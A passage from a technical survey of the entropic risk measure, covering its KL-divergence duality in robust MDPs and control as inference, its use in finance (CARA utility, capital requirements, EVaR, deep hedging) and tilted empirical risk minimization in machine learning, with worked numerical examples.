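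*Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) notes that multiplier preferences penalize every departure from the model by its KL divergence alone, whether or not that kind of error is plausible. It proposes ruling out some distortions completely and penalizing the rest. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) recounts a broader objection that Levin and Williams raised in 2003. They considered the robustness of such rules "somewhat illusory", because policymakers are unsure which model is right, and the candidates differ by far more than small perturbations of a single model. The objection seems right to me as a warning about scope, since a guarantee around one model depends on how well that model was chosen.

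### Opponents in Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process, the distribution of the return depends on many transition probabilities, and a distortion of the whole return is hard to interpret. In 2012 Osogami, in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, showed what it means for the individual steps. He compared the risk-sensitive problem with a robust Markov decision process, in which an opponent chooses the transition probabilities. Over a finite number of steps without discounting, and with rewards that depend only on the state and action, maximizing the entropic value of the return is equivalent to maximizing

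min over Q of E_Q[ sum of rewards + (1/a) × sum of the KL divergences at each step ].

"Equivalent" means that the two problems have the same best action in every state. The proof uses two properties of the entropic value. A reward already received comes out of the formula as a constant, and taking the entropic value of a return given the next state, then the entropic value of the result, gives the entropic value of the return itself. Osogami can then apply the duality to one transition at a time and extend it to the whole run by induction. (His printed equations multiply the divergence by the risk parameter, but his definition of the measure requires dividing by it.) A second theorem lets the opponent distort random rewards as well. If the risky action is played twice, for example, the opponent raises the bad outcome's probability to 0.45 and incurs a penalty of 4.08 each time, for a total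 value of 10.12.

The equivalence is useful in practice because robust problems can be hard to solve directly, whereas dynamic programming solves the risk-sensitive problem efficiently. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) revisits the equivalence in connection with policy gradients and sample complexity.

The duality also limits how badly a policy can do when the real environment differs from the one used in training. Since the entropic value V is a minimum over all Q, every Q satisfies

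E_Q[X] ≥ V − (1/a) KL(Q, P).

If the risky action's true chance of failure is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the bound guarantees an average return of at least 3.52, and the actual average is 4. Noorani and colleagues combine this inequality with a version of Markov's inequality to bound the probability of a bad return. In this example, their bound on the probability of a return of −10 is 0.32, and the true probability is 0.3. The guarantee weakens over a long run because the divergences at each step add up.

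### Outcomes with probability zero

The opponent cannot introduce an outcome that the model rules out at any finite penalty, because tilting multiplies probabilities and zero times any number is zero. Even as a goes to infinity, the entropic value goes only to the worst outcome with positive probability. Qiu, Lumbreras and colleagues (2026) state this qualification explicitly in *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization*. The safe action in the example is worth 7 at every a because the model assigns probability 1 to a payoff of 7. If the action could in fact lose 1000, its computed value would still be 7, however large a is.

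Estimates from data have the same problem. The bad outcome has a 12% chance of never appearing in twenty plays of the risky action. If it never appears, the estimated entropic value is 10 for every a, while the true value falls from 8 toward −10 as a rises, so the error is largest at the most cautious settings.

It also complicates the interpretation of experiments. Noorani and colleagues trained agents to balance a pole of length 0.5 on a moving cart and tested them on poles from 0.2 to 0.8 long. The risk-neutral agent's performance fell substantially when the length changed, while the risk-sensitive agent's fell less. But in the usual version of this benchmark, the physics is deterministic. A pole of another length moves to states to which the training model assigns probability zero, so the KL divergence is infinite and the bound above gives no guarantee. The duality therefore does not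 explain why the risk-sensitive agent was more robust.

### When the agent chooses the distribution

A formula of nearly the same form appears in KL-regularized reinforcement learning, where it has a different meaning. There the agent chooses a distribution π over actions and pays for departing from a reference policy π₀. In the one-step case it maximizes

E_π[r] − τ KL(π, π₀),

where r is the expected reward of the action and τ > 0 sets the price. The duality for positive β, with β = 1/τ, gives the optimal value as

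τ log E_π₀[exp(r/τ)],

and the best policy is the reference policy tilted by exp(r/τ). The exponent is positive, but the agent isn't risk-seeking. It really does control its actions, so shifting probability toward the better ones is simply good decision-making. In the entropic objective, the distribution that shifts belongs to the environment, over which the agent has no control.

Control as inference shows what happens when a derivation mixes up the two. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, describes how this approach turns planning into a problem of probability. It attaches to each step a yes-or-no variable for "optimal", with probability exp(r) of a yes. (Subtracting a constant from all rewards keeps these probabilities below 1.) It then computes how likely each action is, given that every answer was yes. In value terms, the calculation is

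Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))],

where a stands for the action here, s′ is the next state, and V is the value of a state. The last term is the entropic value at β = 1. Levine notes that a single very good next state can dominate it even if terrible ones are far more likely.

Suppose that one action pays a sure 7 and another pays 10 with probability 0.2 and −10 with probability 0.8. The gamble has a mean of −6. Starting from equal odds on the two actions, exact inference puts about 80% on the gamble, because exp(10) is about 20 times exp(7) and a fifth of 20 is 4. This correctly describes past runs, since about four in five of the runs in which every answer was yes took the gamble. But it is terrible advice, because choosing the gamble does not raise its chance of paying 10. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) describes the hidden assumption that the next states "conspire"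 to make good outcomes more likely.

Levine corrects this by holding the transition probabilities at their true values and letting only the policy vary. The term log E[exp(V(s′))] then becomes the ordinary average E[V(s′)], and the probability of taking the gamble falls to about two in a million. The correction changes nothing when transitions are deterministic, because each action then has only one possible outcome.

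*Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence* (Ito and Kashima, 2024) combines both mechanisms in one objective. The policy is always a soft maximum over actions, while the transitions enter through (1/β) log E[exp(βV(s′))]. The objective gives Levine's corrected method as β goes to 0 and exact inference as β goes to 1. Negative β produces a cautious agent that still randomizes its actions. Noorani and colleagues make a more direct link by presenting maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards random behavior, as a special case of the exponential objective. Their argument assumes a uniform distribution over trajectories. Ito and Kashima criticize a similar assumption, that costs are uniformly distributed, because it generally fails.

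### Heavy tails

All of these results need E[exp(−aX)] to be finite. Bounded rewards guarantee this, and Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, Strzalecki, and Noorani and colleagues all assume boundedness. For unbounded rewards, the tail of large losses decides the matter when the agent is risk-averse. A normally distributed loss causes no trouble. An exponentially distributed loss with mean m has entropic risk

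−(1/a) log(1 − am),

which is finite only for a < 1/m. With a mean loss of 5, the entropic risk is 6.93 at a = 0.1, 15.8 at a = 0.19, and infinite from a = 0.2 on.

If the opponent moves a small probability ε to a loss near x, the average loss rises by about εx. Under an exponential tail, the relative-entropy penalty for this move is about εx/(am). The threshold is therefore 1/m, because once a exceeds it, the added loss outgrows the penalty as x increases. If the probability of exceeding x falls only like a power of x, the penalty grows like log x, and the opponent can raise the average loss net of the penalty without limit at any a > 0. A lognormal loss has the same problem even though all its cumulants are finite, so checking the cumulants does not reveal it.

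Blier-Wong and colleagues mention a related result by Pomatto and colleagues. On a space that allows unbounded losses, mean-variance measures are the only finite-valued risk measures that satisfy Normalization and Strong Risk Aversion and add up over independent losses. For bounded losses, the entropic risk also satisfies these conditions.

An estimate from a sample can't reveal that the true entropic risk is infinite, because the average of finitely many exponentials is always finite. With n observations, the estimated entropic risk is at least the largest observed loss minus (log n)/a. For a power-law loss, the largest observation grows much faster than log n, so the estimate keeps growing as n increases. Capping the losses makes the true value finite, but that value depends heavily on the cap.

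## What the measure means in financial decision theory

So far a = 0.1 has been a given number. Financial decision theory treats a as a property of a person or firm, which an analyst can find out by asking about simple gambles. In this theory, the entropic risk is the cash that a risky position requires, or the price that someone should charge for taking it on.

### Constant absolute risk aversion

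Toda (2017), in *Risk Aversion*, introduces the standard measure with a choice between bearing a small gamble ε, whose mean is zero, and paying a fixed sum k to avoid it. Someone with wealth w is indifferent between the two if

E[u(w + ε)] = u(w − k).

Expanding the left side to second order and the right side to first order gives

k ≈ ½ r(w) Var(ε), where r(w) = −u″(w)/u′(w).

The amount k is the risk premium. The factor r(w) from the shift-additivity argument is the Arrow–Pratt coefficient of absolute risk aversion, named after Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt, who developed it in the 1960s.

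For exponential utility, u′(x) = exp(−ax) and u″(x) = −a exp(−ax), so r(w) = a at every level of wealth. Wealth doesn't affect the choice between large gambles either, because extra wealth w multiplies E[exp(−aX)] by the same factor, exp(−aw), for every available action and so leaves their order unchanged.

Under logarithmic utility, r(w) = 1/w, so richer people are less averse to a given gamble. With wealth of 20, a person with this utility values the risky action at 6.88 and prefers the safe action, which is worth 7. With wealth of 100, they value the risky action at 7.81 and choose it. An exponential decision maker with a = 0.1 values the risky action at 5.06 at either level of wealth.

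### Normal returns and one risky asset

If X is normal with mean μ and variance σ², completing the square in the exponent gives

−ax − (x − μ)²/(2σ²) = −(x − μ + aσ²)²/(2σ²) − aμ + a²σ²/2.

The first term on the right belongs to another normal density, which integrates to 1. Hence E[exp(−aX)] = exp(−aμ + a²σ²/2), and the certainty equivalent is

C = μ − (a/2)σ².

The risk premium is now exactly half of a times the variance, however large the gamble.

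Suppose an investor puts an amount x into a risky asset and the rest into a safe one. Each dollar in the risky asset earns a normally distributed return with mean m and variance s² in excess of the safe return. Apart from a constant that depends on wealth, the certainty equivalent is xm − (a/2)x²s², which is highest at

x* = m/(as²).

With m = 0.05, s = 0.2 and a = 0.00001 per dollar, the investor buys $125,000 of the asset. Someone worth $200,000 and someone worth $20 million buy the same amount if they have the same a. In *Bridging Stochastic Control and Deep Hedging*, Arzel and Lehdili (2026) derive the corresponding rule for continuous trading and extend it to an investor who has sold an option on the asset. Without trading costs, this investor holds the shares that offset the option, plus the same speculative holding as if they had not sold the option.

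Returns are rarely normal, but a similar result holds for other distributions when a is small. *Restricted Entropic and Quadratic Hedging in the Small-Risk-Aversion Limit* (2026) proves that, under an integrability condition on the tails, the outcomes of the best entropic strategies converge to those of the strategy with the smallest mean squared error as a goes to zero. The mean-variance approximation of a fixed gamble is not enough to prove this, because the best strategy changes with a.

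### The cash that makes a position acceptable

Regulators want banks and insurers to hold enough capital against their risky positions, and a risk measure can specify how much is enough. Hu credits the theory of convex risk measures to Föllmer and Schied (2002) and Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin (2002). *Entropy Coherent and Entropy Convex Measures of Risk* (Laeven and Stadje, 2011) describes the risk of a position in this theory as the least capital that its holder must add to make it safe.

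For the entropic risk, a position is acceptable if its expected exponential utility is at least zero, which means that E[exp(−aX)] is at most 1. Adding cash c multiplies this expectation by exp(−ac). The smallest sufficient amount therefore solves exp(−ac) E[exp(−aX)] = 1, and the solution is

c = (1/a) log E[exp(−aX)],

the entropic risk. At a = 1 the holder of the risky action has to add 7.70. At a = 0.1 the requirement is −5.06, so the holder can take cash out. "Acceptable" does not mean solvent in every case. Even after adding 7.70, the holder has one chance in ten of ending up 2.30 short.

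### Pricing by indifference

The same calculation gives a price for taking on a risk. The seller's indifference price is the payment that leaves the seller as well off as without the deal. Arzel and Lehdili trace the idea to a 1989 paper by Hodges and Neuberger. For a seller with no other risks and no way to hedge, the price of a contract that pays out Z is (1/a) log E[exp(aZ)].

Consider insurance that pays 20 if the risky action fails. A seller with a = 0.1 must charge at least 4.94, which is also the most that a holder of the risky action with the same a will pay, so neither can gain from the trade. A seller with a = 0.01 must charge at least 2.19, so any price between 2.19 and 4.94 benefits both the seller and the holder.

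*Deep Hedging* (Buehler, Gonon and colleagues, 2018) shows that if trading is free and unrestricted and some trading strategy reproduces the payout exactly, the indifference price is the cost of that strategy, whatever the risk aversion *a*. Risk aversion affects the price only to the extent that some risk or trading cost remains.

### Why size matters

At a = 0.1, two independent plays of the risky action are worth 10.12, while one play at double stakes is worth 1.50. Both have a mean of 16, but the chance of losing 20 is one in a hundred for two plays and one in ten for one play at double stakes. For two plays, independence makes the average of exp(−a(X₁ + X₂)) the product of the two separate averages, 0.603². Taking −10 log turns this product into a sum, 5.06 + 5.06. For one play at double stakes, the average is 0.9 × exp(−2) + 0.1 × exp(2) = 0.861, and −10 log 0.861 is 1.50.

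Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis (2026), in *Distributional Deep Hedging*, state the general rule. If V_a is the entropic value at risk aversion a, then

V_a(cX) = c V_ca(X).

Doubling the stakes thus gives twice the value that the original stakes would have at double the risk aversion. Here that value is 1.50, twice the risky action's 0.75 at a = 0.2. As the stakes grow, the value rises to a peak of 5.11 at 1.1 times the original stakes, then falls, reaching zero at about 2.2 times. A position can therefore be good when small and bad when large, which is how most investors see it.

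Additivity over independent plays is harder to accept. With a fixed a, repeating a gamble never makes it more attractive, so someone who refuses one risky play also refuses a thousand. A thousand risky plays are worth 5,060 and a thousand safe actions 7,000, yet the total from the risky plays would fall below 7,000 less than once in 100,000 times.

Sharing a risk can make it acceptable to partners who would each refuse it alone. If ten partners, each with a = 0.1, split a single play equally, its total value to them is V_0.01(X) = 7.81, so they should take it. The subscript is 0.01 because their values of 1/a add up, from 10 each to 100 together.

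### Asking for a risk tolerance

The quantity 1/a is the risk tolerance. It has the same unit as the reward, which makes it easier to discuss than a. A decision analyst can ask a client to imagine a coin toss that pays R on heads and costs R/2 on tails, and to name the largest R at which they would still accept. At that point

½ exp(−aR) + ½ exp(aR/2) = 1.

Writing y for exp(aR/2) turns this into y³ − 2y² + 1 = 0. The solution above 1 is the golden ratio, 1.618, so aR = 2 log 1.618 = 0.962. The client's answer is therefore about 4% below their risk tolerance. Someone whose largest acceptable bet is winning $1,000 against losing $500 has a tolerance of about $1,040, or an a of 0.00096 per dollar. The running example's a = 0.1 corresponds to a largest acceptable bet of winning 9.6 against losing 4.8.

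The units of a are "per dollar" because the exponent ax has to be a pure number. A value of a estimated from a client's answers about dollar gambles is meaningless for a reward in points until someone decides how many dollars a point is worth. It is also useful to repeat the question with gambles of other shapes and sizes, because if the answers imply very different values of a, exponential utility does not describe this client.

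### Value-at-risk, CVaR and EVaR

Other risk measures can also be read as required cash, with a different test of what is acceptable. Hamm, Salfeld and Weber (2013), in *Stochastic Root Finding for Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, define value-at-risk (VaR) at level α as the smallest amount of cash that, added to a position, keeps the probability of a loss at or below α. VaR ignores the size of the remaining losses and, unlike CVaR, can penalize diversification. For example, if a loan loses 10 with probability 0.04, it requires no cash at α = 0.05. Holding half of each of two such independent loans requires 5, because the probability that at least one fails is 0.078, which is above α.

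Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), which Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced in 2011, comes from the Chernoff bound. For any a > 0, exp(a(L − ℓ)) is at least 1 whenever the loss L reaches ℓ, so

P(L ≥ ℓ) ≤ exp(−aℓ) E[exp(aL)].

Setting the right side equal to α and solving for ℓ gives

ℓ = (1/a) log E[exp(aL)] + (1/a) log(1/α).

This is the entropic risk plus a charge that depends on α. The probability of a loss of at least ℓ is at most α whichever a one uses, so the smallest such ℓ is the most useful:

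EVaR = inf over a > 0 of { (1/a) log E[exp(aL)] + (1/a) log(1/α) }.

The user chooses only α, and the formula determines a separate a for each position. For the risky action at α = 0.2, the best a is 0.203. Doubling the stakes halves the best a, which cancels the effect of the larger stakes.

| Measure | Cash needed for the risky action | At double stakes | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic risk, a = 0.1 | −5.06 | −1.50 | no |
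| VaR, α = 0.2 | −10 | −20 | no |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| EVaR, α = 0.2 | 7.30 | 14.59 | yes |

EVaR is never below CVaR at the same α, and CVaR is never below VaR. The gaps here are wide because the bad outcome has a probability of only 0.1. It doesn't affect VaR at α = 0.2, but it brings EVaR close to the worst case.

EVaR is also the highest average loss over all distributions Q whose KL divergence from the reference distribution is at most log(1/α), which explains why it is coherent. Doubling the loss doubles its average under every Q, so it doubles the highest average as well. The highest average of a sum of two losses is at most the sum of their highest averages, because no single Q can give either loss an average above its own maximum. The entropic risk fails the doubling test because it subtracts a KL penalty from the average under each Q, and for a given Q that penalty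 stays the same when the loss doubles, so it becomes smaller relative to the increase in average loss that Q produces. The drawback of EVaR is that the best a changes from one position to the next, which complicates decisions over many steps.

### Objections

Constant absolute risk aversion is wrong as a description of how people behave over a lifetime, since few would think about a $1,000 gamble in the same way after inheriting a million dollars. It is a better approximation for gambles that are small relative to wealth, because most smooth utilities have a nearly constant r over that range, and an analyst can reassess r after the inheritance. For a program whose reward is a score, it is unclear what "wealth" would mean. Interpreting the measure as capital requires shift-additivity, which among ordinary certainty equivalents essentially only linear and exponential utility provide. Laeven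 and Stadje extend this result, under technical conditions, to decision makers who do not fully trust any single probability model.

The economist Matthew Rabin raised a more troubling objection in 2000. He showed that expected utility cannot explain caution over small sums without implying absurd caution over large ones. Exponential utility makes this easy to check. Suppose someone turns down a coin toss that pays $110 or costs $100, as many people would. Then

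½ exp(100a) + ½ exp(−110a) ≥ 1,

which requires a to be at least 0.00091 per dollar. Now offer this person a coin toss that costs $800 on tails and pays a billion dollars on heads. The prize can at most reduce its own term to zero, but ½ exp(800a) is already 1.03, so they must refuse. No prize could change this.

Rabin's argument applies to concave utilities of wealth in general. Defenders of other utilities can reply that the person would accept the small bet at some other level of wealth, but under exponential utility the choice is the same at every level. The practical lesson is to set a by the largest stakes that matter. With a risk tolerance of $100,000, the premium on the $110 bet is less than six cents against an average gain of $5, so the decision maker accepts it and is cautious only about losses large enough to matter. This is reasonable for a machine or a firm, though people don't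 behave this way.

Choosing a value for *a* is still difficult. Holt and Laury, in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, remarked that experiments had given little guidance on risk aversion, although economic theory relies on it throughout. Sometimes we can avoid the problem by finding the value of *a* at which the decision changes. In the running example this is 0.044, a risk tolerance of about 23, and a client may find it easy to say whether their own tolerance is above or below 23.

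### Deep hedging

In deep hedging, a neural network learns to minimize the entropic risk. A bank that has sold an option can offset part of the risk by trading the underlying share, but some risk remains because trades cost money and take place only at certain times. Buehler and colleagues leave the trading to a network that receives market data and the current holdings at each date and outputs new holdings. The profit on each simulated market path is the gains from trading minus the trading costs and the option's payout. Training minimizes the average of exp(−a × profit). The logarithm can be left out because it does not move the minimum, and without it small batches give unbiased gradients. The indifference price is the entropic risk after this training minus the entropic risk after a second training without the option.

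They tested the entropic version with daily trading over 30 days and a = 1. In the Black–Scholes model, the textbook model of share prices, theory predicts that small trading costs raise the option's price by an amount proportional to the cost rate to the power 2/3. Multiplying the cost rate by eight should therefore make the increase four times as large. The trained networks reproduced this relationship. They also came very close to it in a model with random volatility and two traded instruments, where no one had proved or calculated it. These results suggest that the training finds nearly optimal hedges. They are little evidence on whether entropic risk is the right measure for a bank, and the researchers used CVaR when they compared their method with a conventional hedge.

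Later work built more of the theory into the network. When trading costs are proportional to the amount traded, the best hedge under exponential utility makes no trades while the holding is inside a band, and otherwise trades only to the nearer edge. The network in *No-Transaction Band Network* (2021) therefore outputs the two edges of the band instead of a holding. Arzel and Lehdili set the initial band width with an approximate formula, proportional to the cube root of the ratio of the cost rate to a, and let the network learn corrections. For a one-year option on a share priced at 1, with a = 1 and no trading costs, their network gives a price of 0.07965, compared with the exact price of 0.07966.

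With costs of 5%, it gives 0.0888, while a conventional dynamic program gives 0.1175. Arzel and Lehdili suggest that either the program's grid is too coarse or the simulated paths contain too few extreme events, but they don't settle which. On a finite price tree like theirs, a seller who never trades needs a price of about 0.089, and the best strategy can't need more than that. The program's price is well above this bound, so it can't be optimal, which suggests that the error is in the program.

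Cherrat and colleagues made a more thorough comparison in November 2026. In their comparison, the seller of a 30-day option hedges at ten dates, with trading costs of 1%. The table shows the cash the seller needs, before counting the premium, as a percentage of the share price. The values of a are per unit of share price, so they correspond to risk tolerances of 4% and 2% of the share price. The "delta hedge" is the Black–Scholes rule, which ignores trading costs.

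| Price model | a | Learned hedge | Dynamic program | Delta hedge | No hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without jumps | 25 | 3.55 | 3.53 | 4.35 | 4.86 |
| Without jumps | 50 | 3.84 | 3.81 | 4.47 | 9.85 |
| With jumps | 25 | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.79 | 7.95 |
| With jumps | 50 | 5.39 | 5.33 | 11.01 | 25.94 |

The learned hedge comes within 2% of the dynamic program in every case, although the program's figure in the last row failed the researchers' own accuracy check. The delta hedge works reasonably well without jumps. With jumps, which hit about one path in thirteen, doubling a more than doubles the cash the delta hedge needs. Training is also harder there, because a few very bad paths get most of the weight. A second method, which learns from random variations in the trades instead of differentiating through the simulation, was 10% short in the last case.

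All these figures depend on using a finite set of simulated paths. In the exact price models, the share price has such a heavy upper tail that a seller who holds less than one share over any interval of time has infinite entropic risk, though CVaR would stay finite.

Cherrat and colleagues also avoid having to choose a before training. They train a network to predict the whole distribution of profits under a given hedge, from which anyone can calculate the entropic value for any a, or the CVaR at any level, without retraining. If the predicted distribution is exact, choosing each trade by its entropic value for a given a produces a hedge at least as good as the original hedge for that a. They have no such guarantee when the network has learned the distribution only approximately.

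## Exponentially smoothed losses

Deep hedging minimizes the entropic risk over a finite set of simulated market paths. The same formula works for any finite set of losses, such as a model's losses on its n training examples. If the model has parameters θ and its loss on example i is ℓᵢ, the entropic risk is

S(θ) = (1/a) log[ (1/n) Σ exp(aℓᵢ) ],

where Σ adds up over the examples. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, which is the case a = 0. When a is positive and large, S is a smooth stand-in for the largest loss. Researchers in optimization used it for that purpose long before it became popular in machine learning.

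### Staying close to the maximum

Let M be the largest of the n losses. No term in the sum exceeds exp(aM), so the average of the terms is at most exp(aM). One term equals exp(aM) and the others are positive, so the average is also at least exp(aM)/n. Taking logarithms and dividing by a gives

M − (log n)/a ≤ S ≤ M.

S reaches the upper end when all the losses are equal, and comes close to the lower end when one loss is far above the rest. *Accelerating Min-Max Optimization with Application to Minimal Bounding Sphere* (2019) proves the bound for the sum of the exponentials instead of their average. Using the sum adds (log n)/a to S, so the smoothed value lies above the largest loss, but the best θ is the same.

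By the same bound, the θ that minimizes S has a largest loss at most (log n)/a above the lowest that any θ can achieve. With a thousand examples, an a of about 70 is enough to keep this gap within 0.1.

The idea goes back to 1972, when Barry Kort and Dimitri Bertsekas proposed an exponential penalty for constrained optimization. Minimizing the largest loss is a constrained problem: find the smallest z such that ℓᵢ ≤ z for every example. Replacing each constraint with an exponential penalty of weight 1/n gives the total cost in the optimized certainty equivalent, with z as the advance payment. Its minimum over z is S. Xu's *Smoothing Method for Minimax Problems* uses the same penalty in a general method for minimizing a maximum. *On Solving Large-Scale Finite Minimax Problems using Exponential Smoothing* (Pee and Royset, 2011) extends such methods to problems with very many functions, which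 arise in engineering design and control.

### Which examples count

The gradient of S is a weighted average of the gradients of the individual losses:

∇S = Σ wᵢ∇ℓᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(aℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aℓⱼ).

These weights are the tilted probabilities for a reference distribution that gives each example probability 1/n. The hardest examples get more weight when a is positive and less when a is negative.

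Suppose three measurements of the same quantity give 0, 1 and 5, and the model is a single estimate θ with squared loss (x − θ)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, θ = 2, where the three losses are 4, 1 and 9.

| a | Weight of 0 at θ = 2 | Weight of 1 at θ = 2 | Weight of 5 at θ = 2 | S at θ = 2 | Best θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.047 | 0.952 | 0.000 | 2.05 | 0.50 |
| −0.1 | 0.338 | 0.457 | 0.205 | 4.15 | 0.93 |
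| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 4.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.295 | 0.219 | 0.486 | 5.22 | 2.32 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.993 | 7.91 | 2.50 |

At a = 1, the measurement 5 has nearly all the weight, so a gradient step moves the estimate toward it. The estimate stops near 2.5, where the measurements 0 and 5 both have a loss of 6.25. The largest loss falls from 9 to 6.25, while the average rises only from 4.67 to 4.92. Under the bound, the largest loss could be as much as 1.10 above its lowest possible value, but it is only 0.005 above.

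At a = −1, the best estimate is practically the average of the two values other than 5. This is an improvement if the 5 came from an instrument error, but not if the quantity really jumps to 5 now and then.

A negative a can also create false solutions. In the example, θ = 5 fits one measurement perfectly and gives the other two almost no weight. S is higher there (1.10) than at θ = 0.5 (0.66), but a gradient search that starts near 5 will stay near 5. Li and colleagues therefore start from a = 0 and lower a gradually.

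### Closeness against smoothness

The maximum has a kink wherever one example overtakes another as the worst. S rounds off the kink, but less and less as a grows. For a single parameter, the curvature of S is

(weighted average of the losses' curvatures) + a × (variance of their slopes under the weights).

At θ = 2.5, the losses for 0 and 5 have slopes of 5 and −5, and each has nearly half the weight. The curvature is therefore about 2 + 25a, which is 27 at a = 1 and 252 at a = 10. Gradient descent has to take correspondingly smaller steps to avoid overshooting. For a negative a, the second term lowers the curvature, which makes the false solution at 5 possible.

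Pee and Royset prove that, for strongly convex functions with bounded derivatives, the curvature of the smoothed loss grows at most in proportion to a. Each step of gradient descent then reduces the remaining error by at least a fraction proportional to 1/a. Making the smoothed loss ten times closer to the maximum can therefore take about ten times as many steps. They recommend keeping a small at first and raising it as the search nears a solution. In their tests, this approach was competitive with established methods, especially when many functions were nearly tied for the largest.

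Exponential smoothing is nearly optimal by one natural measure of smoothness. Samakhoana and Grimmer (2025), in *An Elementary Proof of the Near Optimality of LogSumExp Smoothing*, consider convex functions of n losses whose weights change by at most h in total when no loss changes by more than h. The sum version of S at a = 1 has this property and exceeds the maximum by up to log n. They prove that, for large n, every such function that never falls below the maximum must exceed it somewhere by at least about 0.81 log n. They also construct slightly better functions for every n, so the exponential is not exactly optimal. The result depends on how changes in the losses are measured. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the best possible gap is at most 1/4 for any n, and the exponential is far from optimal.

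### Tilted empirical risk minimization

*Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2020) proposed S, where a can be positive or negative, as a general replacement for empirical risk, the average loss on the training data. Parts of the idea already existed. For example, with squared loss and a negative a, S is equivalent to a loss that statisticians studied for robust regression in 2013. The paper's new claim was that one formula could handle problems for which researchers had built separate methods.

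Two of their experiments concern wrong labels. In one, a linear model predicts the biological activity of chemical compounds, but a share of the training targets are random numbers. In the other, a neural network classifies small photographs from CIFAR-10, and a share of the training labels are random. Both use a = −2 and measure performance on clean test data. The last row of the table shows the result of training without the corrupted examples, which nobody could identify in practice.

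| Training method | Regression error, 40% noise | Regression error, 80% noise | Image accuracy, 40% noise | Image accuracy, 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 2.83 | 4.74 | 71.9% | 28.4% |
| Best specialized method tested | 1.51 | 4.07 | 75.0% | 43.3% |
| Tilted loss | 1.10 | 1.68 | 76.8% | 45.5% |
| Average loss, clean examples only | 1.07 | 1.04 | 82.0% | 79.2% |

At 20% noise, the best specialized methods did about as well as the tilted loss. The regression result at 80% noise is striking because four out of five targets are meaningless. The result is possible because the random targets are unrelated to the compounds, while the clean examples share a pattern. When Li and colleagues gave the outliers their own pattern, the tilted loss fitted the outliers instead. In the image experiment, most of the damage at 80% noise remained with the tilted loss.

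The tilt can also apply to groups of examples. Li and colleagues simulated 100 people labeling CIFAR-10, 80 of whom chose labels at random, and weighted each person's labels by that person's average loss. Accuracy was 82.5%, as good as training without the 80 bad labelers. An earlier method designed for this problem reached 77.7%.

Setting a > 0 at the group level makes performance more even across groups. In the longer 2023 paper, Li and colleagues trained vehicle classifiers on data from 23 sensors. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 85.3%, but 42.1% on the worst tenth of the sensors. With a = 0.1, the average was the same and accuracy on the worst tenth rose to 70.7%. A method designed for fairness in this setting reached 70.4% on the worst tenth.

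Rare classes and wrong labels are harder to handle together, because both produce large losses but require opposite signs of a. The solution in these papers is to tilt twice, with a negative a among the examples of each class and a positive a among the classes. On an HIV-1 dataset with 20 common examples for every rare one and 30% of the labels reshuffled, ordinary training classified 24.0% of the rare class and 83.1% of all examples correctly. Double tilting raised these figures to 77.8% and 90.0%. HAR, a more complicated method built for this combination, classified 80.0% of the rare class correctly but only 86.7% of all examples.

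HAR's advantage was clearer on CIFAR-10 when the wrong labels were plausible, such as "dog" for a cat. It correctly classified 63.5% of images in the affected classes, compared with 58.5% for double tilting and 52.9% for ordinary training. Double tilting also reduced accuracy on the other classes by about three points.

I think these experiments make a good case for trying the formula before building something more elaborate. They are weaker evidence that it works without knowledge of the data, because the researchers knew which kind of problem they had introduced in each case and chose the sign of a accordingly. For positive a, the researchers used validation data to choose a value between 0.1 and 200. Li and colleagues warn that a badly chosen a can magnify the effect of corrupted data.

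Others have since used tilted losses for private training, image segmentation and federated learning. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025) applies them to outlier detection and robust regression in online learning, where data arrive over time. Qiu and colleagues used them in quantum optimization.

### From training data to new data

A low entropic risk on the training examples doesn't guarantee a low entropic risk on new ones. Lee and colleagues bound the difference for all optimized certainty equivalents, assuming that the examples are independent draws from one distribution and that losses lie between 0 and M. With high probability, the model with the lowest risk on the training data has a true risk of at most

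(lowest true risk of any model in the class) + K × (flexibility term + constant × M/√n).

The flexibility term measures how well the models' losses can match random plus and minus signs. It also shrinks like 1/√n for standard model classes. K is the steepest slope of the disutility function over the possible range.

For the exponential, K is exp(aM), which is about 148 at a = 1 and M = 5. Since the error shrinks only with the square root of n, offsetting this factor takes about 22,000 times as much data. The bound is a worst case, but the difficulty is partly real, because a rare large loss may never appear in the training data.

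Lee and colleagues also bound the average loss of a model trained to minimize one of these risks. In this bound, K multiplies only the standard deviation of the losses under the model with the lowest average loss. If some model in the class has almost no loss on any example, this term is close to zero, and risk-averse training raises the average loss only slightly. This is because a model with zero loss on every example is optimal for every a.

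When a is negative, the loss need not be bounded. In *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025) use the tilt to estimate the ordinary average loss on new data. They require only that the loss raised to some power 1 + ε have a finite average, with ε between 0 and 1. This is enough because exp(aℓ) lies between 0 and 1, so no single huge loss can dominate the estimate. However, the estimate tends to be too low. If a approaches zero at the right rate as n grows, the total error shrinks like n^(−ε/(1+ε)), or 1/√n when ε = 1. Their main theorem covers a finite set of models, and they describe ways to extend it.

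With contaminated training data, their bound has an extra term. Making *a* more negative can reduce this term, but it raises others. They choose *a* by minimizing part of the bound. In a classification test with 1,000 training examples and 35% Gaussian outliers, this choice gave an average loss of 0.20 on clean data, compared with 0.30 for ordinary training and 0.16 for the best *a* found in a search. The improvement was at most 0.02 with heavy-tailed outliers, where one might expect a larger benefit.

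For positive a, *Quantum Learning with Tunable Loss Functions* (2025) gives a guarantee when a is small and losses lie between 0 and 1. A guarantee as general as the one for negative a is impossible, because the entropic risk of an unbounded loss can be infinite.

### Fixed examples and changing outcomes

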